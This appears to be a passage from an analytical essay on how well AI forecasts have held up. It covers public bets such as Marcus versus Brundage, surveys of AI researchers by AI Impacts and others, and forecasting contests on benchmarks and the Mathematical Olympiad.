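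Marcus also pointed out that the five prompts had been public for three years. A company could have trained its model on them, or on many similar examples made for the purpose, without giving it any broader skill. That is a good reason to use secret prompts, but such training doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's success. By Marcus's account, the model also correctly drew a scene that was not in the bet, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. The model seems to have learned something that carried over to new scenes of similar difficulty, but not to scenes with more parts or very unusual ones.

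Alexander ran into the same limit when he asked GPT-4o for a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. The model couldn't get it quite right. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and he expected the problem to disappear when systems could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and then continue. Marcus blamed limits inherent in language models and predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

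In April 2026, Willison posted an image from ChatGPT Images 2.0 that favours Alexander. It shows a horse riding an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle. Marcus had used a horse riding an astronaut as an example of what image generators got wrong in 2022. The model gave the astronaut prehensile toes and added a road sign that nobody had asked for. A single image that someone chose to post can't establish how often the model succeeds. Marcus's forecast also doesn't define "easy". In 2025 he found half a dozen failures in less than an hour, so a fair test in December 2027 might give a tester an hour with the best generator then available.

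### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus had stayed out of the 2022 bet because he thought it was "a stupid bet". On 30 December 2024 he made his own bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October. Marcus and Brundage (2024) list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide.

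Two of the tasks need more than text:

- watch a new mainstream film, know when to laugh, follow the plot twists, summarise it without inventing anything, and answer questions about the characters' motives
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it

The other eight can be done entirely in text:

- answer questions about a new novel that go beyond its literal words
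- write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts
- write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases
- reliably produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description or from conversation with a non-expert
- write books of Pulitzer Prize quality
- write screenplays of Oscar quality
- make scientific discoveries of Nobel Prize quality
- turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

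The threshold makes the bet harder for Brundage to win than the length of the list suggests. If a system failed only the three tasks at the level of a Pulitzer, an Oscar and a Nobel, it would complete seven, one short of the threshold, and he would lose. If it also could not follow a film, it would have to complete two of those three for him to win. As one commenter noted, few people can do any of the three, so AI could match most people at most mental work and Brundage could still lose.

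Brundage put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000, and the loser's money goes to a charity that the winner chooses. Both men promised to donate their full stakes whatever the result, so Brundage would give up only the choice of charity by losing. If he considers money given to Marcus's charity wasted, he would need to think his chance of winning was above 91% to expect a gain. Both men warned readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds, which reflect Brundage's.

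Outsiders were less confident than Brundage. In an early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance of winning. Forecasts for single tasks can be much higher. In *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, Ren and Khoja (2025) gave an 85% chance that AI would meet the legal-brief standard by the end of 2027. If all ten tasks were independent and each had an 85% chance, Brundage would win about 82% of the time, compared with 38% if each had a 70% chance.

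Marcus was well ahead at the end of 2025. Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* judged that AI could do fewer than four of the ten tasks, though it could perhaps pass the reading task. AI coding has since improved a lot. In January 2026, one developer used an agent to build a basic web browser whose code was long enough for the coding task, but the bet requires code that is reliably free of bugs. Marcus probably still had the easier side in October 2026, because Brundage wins only if AI can do nearly all the tasks, including at least one of the prize-level ones. The judges could take months after the deadline to decide. They may count a task as possible even if nobody has built a system for it, provided that building one would take only a modest effort, such as a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

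### Video that models can and cannot follow

The film task combines several abilities that researchers usually test separately. A viewer must recognise people across scenes, connect what they say with what they do, and remember an early clue for an hour or more. Comedy also tests timing, since a laugh ten seconds late suggests the viewer missed the joke. The film must be new, and the system can't read reviews, because otherwise it might repeat a plot summary without following the film.

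Models are now much closer to this. Flamingo processed ten seconds of video, as 30 frames at three per second, without sound. *Audio-Visual Flamingo* (July 2026) describes an open model for long and complex videos with sound. One worked example, on a television broadcast about President Biden's farewell address, connects a shot of his family with a host's later comment that they were all dressed in black, and then with a graphic about public opinion of his presidency. The moments it cites span about four minutes.

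A two-hour film is thirty times as long. The example also shows how hard such answers are to grade. The answer concludes that the broadcast treats the speech as a kind of funeral, which a reader could find perceptive or think reads too much into dark clothes. The bet's questions about characters and plot twists are easier to check, but its judges will still have to decide what counts as a good account of a character's motives.

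Models have had more trouble judging exact positions and shapes than recognizing what things are. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* (Ramachandran et al., 2026) tested general models on six standard computer-vision tasks. They did not come close to the best specialist systems on any task, and they did notably worse on geometric tasks than on semantic ones. GPT-4o was the best of the models that don't reason at length before answering, ranking first on four of the six tasks. Reasoning models such as o3 did better on the geometric tasks. Both GPT-4o and o3 are well behind the strongest models of late 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

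The gap between general and specialist systems already existed in 2022. Flamingo's best score on the ImageNet test that year was 77.3%, slightly below the 77.9% of the vision network inside it and far below the 90.9% of the best specialist system. Flamingo could talk about pictures, which the specialist could not, but it was worse at naming what was in them. A similar weakness might matter much more for refereeing a sport than for following a romance.

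In December 2025, Ren and Khoja gave a 40% chance that by the end of 2026, an AI could tell from video whether a chess player had broken the touch-move rule, which requires players to move a piece they deliberately touch if it has a legal move. The system would have to miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations, and testers would need ample opportunity to look for games that fooled it. Unlike the judges of the Marcus and Brundage bet, whoever resolves this question needs a system that people have tested, so a negative result could mean that nobody had tried to build one.

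### The challenges to Elon Musk

Marcus also tried to bet with Elon Musk, who had said in 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. That June, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) raised the proposed stake to half a million dollars in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. In 2024 Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year" (2025). Marcus challenged him again, and according to Marcus (2024) in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, the investor Damion Hankejh offered within moments to raise the stake to $10 million.

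Musk does not seem to have accepted either offer. Marcus would probably have won the later bet, since Taylor graded the forecast "mostly false". But she added that AI's uneven abilities made the forecast difficult to evaluate, so with $10 million at stake, Marcus and Musk would have disputed the result.

Musk may have believed what he said even though he didn't accept Marcus's bet. Half a million dollars is a trivial amount for him, but losing could have embarrassed him, and he may have disliked the terms. An unaccepted offer is better evidence of the confidence of the person who made it than of the other person's doubt, though someone who expects a refusal can name a large sum with little risk.

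### What a bet adds to a quotation

People who bet have to say what they mean before they know the result. Alexander's early claim of victory failed because he had agreed that the scene had to be correct in every detail, and his critics could check the images against that requirement. If he had predicted only that composition would soon be solved, he could have declared success in September 2022 and defended it by pointing to how much the images had improved. His opponent also had a reason to insist on the strict reading, which people don't have when they grade their own forecasts.

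A bettor also has something to lose, though often less than it appears. Alexander risked $100 and, more importantly, his reputation. But with equal stakes, a bet is worth taking for anyone who thinks the chance of winning is a little over 50%, so his win doesn't show whether he was sure or only mildly optimistic. Uneven odds are better evidence of confidence, but only if the money matters to the bettor.

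One win is weak evidence of good judgement, and very few people have made enough bets about AI for anyone to judge their calibration. Opponents also choose each other: Vitor accepted five prompts that Marcus thought proved nothing, so Alexander's win shows little about how he would have done against a sceptic who insisted on secret prompts and nine successes out of ten.

Both sides also have to agree on terms, which may leave out the most important disagreements. Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks, such as cooking a meal in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Some definitions of AGI require physical skills, which their bet won't test.

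### Forecasts of films and voices

Nobody bet against most forecasts about generated video and speech. Some came from surveys that asked researchers when AI would reach milestones in speech, music and video, and Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario included multimodal models. Many others were casual remarks.

Someone in field robotics wrote *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023) to help decide what to work on next. It predicted that realistic generated video in 2026 would be better than DALL-E 3's still images, but would look strange after less than a minute unless people intervened. The forecaster gave each prediction a probability of roughly 40% to 70%, and raised the video forecast before publishing because a friend who read the draft thought it too cautious.

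The forecast was still too cautious about quality. By January 2025, a commenter thought video had already passed DALL-E 3 and that Google's Veo 2 could show the same subject before and after a cut. The forecaster agreed, admitting to having "definitely underestimated video". In another review a year later, the forecaster took credit for correctly predicting that video would progress more slowly than coding. Both judgements could be right, since short clips improved faster than expected while full-length video had not yet taken off.

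Paul Schrader, a film-maker rather than an AI practitioner, who wrote *Taxi Driver*, said in 2025, "I think we're only two years away from the first AI feature" (*2025 in AI predictions* lists this under 2027). More than a year of that period was left when the January 2026 review found that full-length video had not taken off, and the prediction remains open. A film made with generative AI tools had already won an Oscar by then, so it matters whether he meant a film that uses AI or one that AI generates from beginning to end.

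Ren and Khoja were less vague. They gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2029, AI would be able to turn a request for a two-hour crossover of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* into a film more or less comparable to a big-budget studio production. Their deadline is later than Schrader's, but their prediction is much harder to fulfil, since his would come true even if the first AI feature were dreadful.

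The commenter who praised Veo 2 also predicted that within 12 to 16 months, or between January and May 2026, there would be a product like the voice assistant in the 2013 film *Her*, "indistinguishable from the movie version". He said he was "betting" on this, but apparently made no wager with anyone. By January 2026, according to the forecaster's review, models such as Gemini Flash could respond to live video and audio, but not reliably enough to control a robot.

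*OmniVChat* (2026) shows that researchers were still building tests and training data for spoken conversation about live video in September 2026. In one example, set in a corridor of festival lanterns, the grading rules first require a reply in the user's language and also look for signs that the model has perceived the current view, such as a mention of the large glowing lantern at the far right. The assistant in *Her* manages its user's correspondence, composes music and conducts a love affair. The forecast was therefore almost certainly wrong as worded, although somebody who cared only about talking to a machine that can see and hear might call it nearly right.

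## Surveys of AI researchers

Everyone quoted so far chose to make a public forecast. Survey organisers instead write to a list of researchers and ask them all much the same questions. This should reduce the selection effect described earlier, but some respondents may be thinking about the questions for the first time.

### Who answered and what they expected

Surveys of AI researchers date back to 1972, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) identifies 19. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one of the best known, from 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom wrote to 549 people who had attended conferences on AGI or the philosophy of AI, belonged to the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, or were among the field's 100 most cited authors. About two-thirds of the 170 replies came from the conference attendees, who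 had already shown an interest in the subject.

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues used a simpler rule, inviting everyone who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. This gives organisers little room to pick experts who agree with them, and the later surveys below used similar rules. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues used one and also recontacted the 352 people who had answered in 2016.

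*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the results of AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. The 2023 round added authors from four more conferences and journals, who gave much the same answers as the rest. AI Impacts sent out a fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. The figures given here for that round come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio.

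| Survey | People invited | Response rate | People in the analysis | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Conference-goers, a national AI society, highly cited authors | 31% | 170 | 2040–2050 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 21% | 352 | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 20% | 296 | 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 17% | 738 | 2060 |
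| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors from six conferences and journals | 15% | 2,778 | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Authors from the same six | 10% | 1,580 | 2042 |

The surveys used three different standards for human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom used the less demanding one mentioned earlier. Zhang and colleagues asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The other four surveys used the strict definition of HLMI, which covers every task. An easier standard should give an earlier date, and Müller and Bostrom's did. But Zhang and colleagues' 2019 survey gave almost the same date as the 2016 survey, so respondents may not have paid much attention to the definition.

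Between 2016 and 2024 the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18. Most of the drop came after the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT was released that November. Before that, some forecasts had moved later. Zhang and colleagues matched 49 people to their answers from 2016 and found that the group's expected date had moved from 2062 to 2076 in three years, though the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant.

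Opinion may have kept moving since then. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% of them thought AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is much easier to achieve than HLMI. Even with a random sample of that size, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

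### The people who did not reply

One in ten people invited to the December 2024 round responded, which is less unusual than it sounds. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the method, cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and suggested a rate of about 10% for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. A low response rate biases the results only if the people who didn't respond would have given different answers.

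AI Impacts tried to keep people worried about AI from being overrepresented in its 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so not many left when they saw what the survey was about.

For the 2023 round, the team also looked up details of people who had not replied. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond expected HLMI sooner. Correcting for this would make the group's predicted date slightly earlier. People who work on AI safety were probably more likely to respond, but only about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in machines smarter than humans.

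The shortage of employees from the leading AI companies is a bigger gap. According to Portfolio, the 2024 organisers thought these employees were probably underrepresented, because their companies publish less and less at the conferences used to find people to invite. Reminders can't fix that, since many of these employees were never invited. If they share their bosses' expectations, a survey with more of them would give an earlier date.

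These checks can't detect researchers who delete the email because they think the question is silly. Based on a small informal poll, Grace thought that perhaps 10% of those who don't reply have reasons related to their opinions. Non-response could therefore have moved the forecast HLMI date by some years, but the wording of the questions makes a much bigger difference.

### From three numbers to one date

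Nobody in these surveys simply names a year. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts asked a random half of the respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the probability that it would exist within certain periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The organisers then worked out the group's date in three steps:

1. They fitted a curve to each person's three answers. The curve, from a family called gamma distributions, starts at zero and rises towards 100%.
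2. They averaged everyone's curves, year by year.
3. They found the year in which the average curve reached 50%.

Suppose three researchers give HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2033, 2050 and 2090 respectively, and a 90%, 45% and 15% chance of existing by 2047. The chances for 2047 average 50%, so 2047 is the group's date. News reports often describe the group's date as the middle researcher's date, which in this example is 2050.

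Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. Zhang and colleagues preferred to take the median of the numbers that define each curve, which reduces the influence of extreme answers. When they reworked the 2016 answers this way, the date moved only from 2061 to 2058.

The shape of the curve can matter more. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that HLMI may never arrive. For example, a researcher might give HLMI a 10% chance within 10 years, 20% within 20 years and 40% within 50 years. She hasn't said whether or when the chance will reach 50%, but the fitted curve reaches 50% in roughly 65 to 70 years.

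The individual forecasts behind the group's date also differ widely. *2022 ai expert survey results*, AI Impacts' summary of that round, plots the individual curves, and for almost any year and probability, somebody's curve passes close to that point. The 2023 average has a narrower margin of error only because more people answered; they agreed with each other no more than before.

Forecasts depended heavily on whether the survey asked for years or probabilities. In 2023, respondents asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and those asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap was larger than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The shift still seems real, because both rounds combined the two kinds of question, and even the 34-year figure was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022. Changes between rounds are therefore more informative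 than any single date.

### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts also asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls full automation of labour. In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for this was 2116, 69 years after the date for HLMI.

| Milestone, 2023 survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks) | 2027 | 2047 |
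| Full automation of labour (all occupations) | 2037 | 2116 |

The forecast dates for HLMI and full automation are hard to reconcile. If machines could do every task in a surgeon's job better and more cheaply, they could do the job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI, or very soon afterwards. Both questions excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both were about what is feasible rather than what companies would adopt. Yet the gap between the forecasts was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022 and still 56 in December 2024.

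Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And before people gave a date for all occupations, they gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such an occupation may well choose a later date for all occupations.

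The curve-fitting may also contribute. Respondents who gave probabilities usually gave them for dates no more than 50 years ahead, which in the 2023 survey meant 2073. For many of them, a date as late as 2116 would be extrapolated from the fitted curve.

These explanations hardly seem enough to account for the 69-year difference. More likely, many respondents had no settled view and were influenced by whatever they had just read. A third method gave a date close to the one for HLMI. Researchers estimated how far their own area had come towards human level since they joined it, and their answers implied a median of 19 more years at the same pace. This lends some support to the earlier date, but the method covers separate areas of research and assumes that the remaining progress will be no harder than the progress so far.

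People can quote the same survey of AI researchers to support an early date for human-level machines, 2047, or a late one, 2116. Adamczewski's pooled figures, which combine the answers about tasks and occupations, are harder to misuse. They give a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### Milestones with a known outcome

Nobody can grade the HLMI dates yet, but respondents also forecast dozens of narrower achievements, and some of those have happened or are overdue. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander, who also bet on image generators, compared 32 of them with events up to 2023. The table lists eight of the 32, with each survey's median forecast of the year by which the milestone was as likely as not to be reached. The outcomes are Alexander's, except those for the song and the theorems.

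| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Date achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech in various accents as well as a human | 2026 | 2027 | 2022, disputed |
| Turn a video into a new one from a different angle | 2026 | 2027 | 2021, disputed |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 2026 | 2029 | Disputed |
| Write simple Python code, such as a sorting program | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
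| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 if OpenAI's claims hold |

Alexander's article contradicts itself on whether the speech and video milestones had been reached. His table for the 2016 forecasts gives dates for both, but his table for the 2022 forecasts marks them as not yet achieved. OpenAI released a strong transcription model, Whisper, in September 2022, but whether it matched a human depends on the accent, the recording and the person it is compared with. The video milestone is much narrower than what people now mean by generated video. None of the 32 milestones was a film made from a written description, so these forecasts can't show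 whether researchers expected that.

The Top 40 song milestone is hard to grade because it concerns quality. A song could be good enough for the Top 40 but never reach it, or reach it because people were curious about a machine-written song. The State of AI Report counted a similar forecast as correct, but on weak evidence, as described earlier.

AI could write simple code five years before the date researchers predicted in the 2016 survey. Respondents to the 2023 survey considered a harder task, building a payment-processing website from scratch, and gave it at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. Given what coding agents could build by early 2026, it was probably feasible well before 2028, though nobody seems to have tested it against the survey's exact wording.

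The 2016 respondents were too optimistic about laundry. They expected robots to fold it as well as the best humans about five years before AI could do simple programming, but programming came first. Robots have folded clothes in company demonstrations since 2023, but these don't show that they match the best humans, so the laundry milestone probably remains unmet.

The reported forecasts also depend on who analyzed the survey responses. For when an AI-written novel will make the *New York Times* best-seller list, Alexander gives a 2016 forecast of 2046, while Zhang and colleagues, using their own method on the same survey, give 2059. By their method, the 2019 respondents' forecast was 2034.

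### Alexander's test of the 2016 survey

Alexander first judged that the 2016 researchers had been "just right". By his count, six milestones came earlier than they expected and six came later or were overdue. This is a good result, because dates given a 50% chance should be too early about as often as they are too late. The only outcome he found outside the group's 90% range was that AI still could not beat the best Angry Birds players.

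The result is a little less impressive on inspection. His table seems to contain at least seven late or overdue milestones, and two of the six early ones are the disputed entries for speech and video. Excluding those two leaves four early and at least seven late, which suggests that the researchers were somewhat too optimistic. The result was also interim, since 15 of the 32 forecasts were for 2026.

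He then compared the 2022 survey with the same events and found that nine milestones had come earlier than expected and none later. This comparison is unfair because the earliest date in the 2022 list was 2024, so no milestone could have been late when he wrote in 2023.

How early the nine milestones arrived is better evidence that the forecasts were poorly calibrated. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. If the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever arrive that early.

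Three of the nine milestones had already happened before the survey went out. A program called Pluribus beat top poker players in 2019, yet the 2022 respondents expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something AI could already do. That doesn't explain their forecasts of four to ten years for the five milestones that, according to Alexander's judges, ChatGPT reached within about four months of the survey's close. Since a single product reached all five, these forecasts are closer to one large error than to five separate ones.

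The researchers were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach milestones. They still expected Angry Birds to come first. The correlation between how soon they expected a milestone in 2022 and whether AI actually reached it was only about 0.1 to 0.2, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a wait that sounds reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, rather than working out a date, and would pick a similar wait whenever they were asked. His tables support this. In the 2016 list, 15 of the 32 median forecasts were exactly ten years away, and in the 2022 list 16 were exactly five years away. Between the two surveys, the predicted dates moved later by a median of three years. They would have moved six years if respondents had always given the same wait, and not at all if they had kept to their original dates. On this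 view, the essay forecast for 2023 was partly luck, because "about seven years" happened to be right in 2016.

The 2023 survey has a similar oddity. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, but the dates for the 32 narrower tasks that appeared in both rounds moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. One would expect a much earlier date for machines that can do everything to come with much earlier dates for particular tasks. The researchers may have changed their minds about AI in general without reconsidering each task.

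This is less surprising because the respondents are specialists. Someone who has spent ten years improving how robots grip objects has no special knowledge of songwriting or surgery, and perhaps no practice at expressing a hunch as a probability. In the FAQ, Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates, though she thinks the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making policy.

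### The forecast about a famous mathematics problem

The largest apparent error is in the December 2024 survey. Its median date for AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In early September 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had solved one.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth can develop a singularity, a point where a quantity such as its speed becomes infinite. It was one of six problems still open from the seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. RTVI's *Осталось пять «задач тысячелетия»* notes that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published different but closely related results at almost the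 same time.

Nobody has formally validated OpenAI's result, and Todd thinks validation could take several years. If the proof holds, the survey's date was about 28 years too late. The error might be slightly larger, because AI Impacts counts a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. OpenAI may have reached that point some months before the announcement.

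If the proof fails, the forecast is unresolved, but 2054 would still look late. Todd writes that by October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, though this too is mainly OpenAI's claim. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026) reports that the company warned that results without a computer-checked proof could contain errors.

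One milestone reached earlier than predicted is weak evidence about the researchers' calibration. But in 2022 ChatGPT also reached milestones earlier than researchers had predicted, and this forecast came from a survey taken two years after ChatGPT's release, when researchers had already moved many of their dates earlier.

Other forecasters did not do much better. Todd gave such a solution a 7% chance by December 2027, which would give him a Brier score of 0.86 if the proof is accepted. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey of the LEAP expert panel, a quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance by 2040 and another quarter gave it only 30%. According to Todd, one of the few people who predicted the progress in mathematics was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who did so in July 2025. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". How wrong Marcus was depends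 partly on whether mathematicians accept the proof.

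## Forecasting contests and expert panels

Organisers of forecasting contests give every participant the same questions, fix the deadlines and criteria in advance, and score the answers. Some also pay for accuracy. Surveys of researchers offer no prize for being right, and most respondents never learn how they did. Contest participants have usually underestimated AI, especially its benchmark scores and revenue, whereas most of the bold statements in Taylor's collections were overestimates.

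### Jacob Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Two of the benchmarks became well known: MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level.

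| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (recognising images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. The forecasters didn't expect it to pass 50% until 2025, and even that had struck Steinhardt as bold, but it passed 50% in ten months. The researchers published that score on the day of the deadline, and the forecast would have looked much better if they had published it a day later.

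The forecasters' errors could be partly excused by the low prize money, about $20 per question for each participant, and by Hypermind's software, which limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a MATH forecast from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which faced no such limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score in 2026 would be higher than the one already reached in 2022.

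Steinhardt then made his own forecasts for June 2023 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The actual results were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th, so his forecasts were about as good as one can expect. Metaculus users did slightly better. The MMLU result was far outside Hypermind's range for the second year in a row, although Steinhardt had publicly called its forecast too low.

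He also checked his reasoning. He had listed sources of improvement on MATH, such as larger models and better ways of getting them to work step by step, and thought these could easily add 14 percentage points. The score rose by about 18. He had forgotten that larger models would also learn from more data. He acknowledged that two forecasts are too few to show skill, but the list lets readers check whether his reasons were correct too.

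### Experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. They worked in teams, and the institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The 172 questions covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics.

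By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The table gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. The figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
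|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters did so by more, perhaps partly because they followed the news less closely. In July 2022, the model Minerva raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50%. In the first stage of the tournament, around that time, the superforecasters still gave only a 5% chance that the score would exceed 55% in 2024. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better simply because they had heard about Minerva.

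Across all 38 questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had overestimated progress in climate technology, and that the experts did worse on that topic. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

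In both fields, the specialists expected their own technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The AI specialists' better record could reflect knowledge of the subject, or a general optimism that happened to match the progress made in that period.

Individual participants in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but was not enough to beat the trend rule.

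The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks, which means accuracy does not show whose views about the distant future to trust. Only five to nine AI specialists answered the tournament's questions about the arrival of AGI and advanced AI, so one or two people could have moved the specialists' medians substantially.

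### The Olympiad gold medal

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had also publicly disagreed about the Olympiad outcome, the one that surprised the tournament's participants most. The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students, with six problems over two days. Christiano set out their forecasts in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold, under its time limits, in any year from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

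They staked credibility instead of money, and Christiano measured it in bits. To calculate the winner's gain, one divides the probability he gave to the actual outcome by the probability his opponent gave it, and takes the logarithm to base 2:

- If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit.
- If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13, or about an eighth of a bit.

The difference is fair because both men thought gold unlikely. Its absence would have been hardly any evidence for one over the other.

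On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced a gold-medal result. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei as saying the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. Google DeepMind announced its own gold the following Monday. One reader of Christiano's post at first doubted that OpenAI's result met the terms, but a prediction market on the question later resolved yes, and Christiano agreed.

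If one treats the two forecasts as exactly 8% and 16%, Christiano's Brier score is 0.85 and Yudkowsky's is 0.71. Yudkowsky won with a poor forecast, though it was much better than the superforecasters' 2.3%, which scores 0.95. The prediction market had started far higher, but its early price did not reflect a settled consensus, since a single user moved it from 58% to 40% soon after the market opened.

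Commenters on Christiano's post focused on luck and specialised programs. They pointed out that some years have several geometry or inequality problems that a dedicated solver could handle, and that solving four or five problems can be enough for gold. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI claimed to have used only general-purpose techniques, which makes the result more informative about AI in general than a win by the specialised solvers some commenters had in mind.

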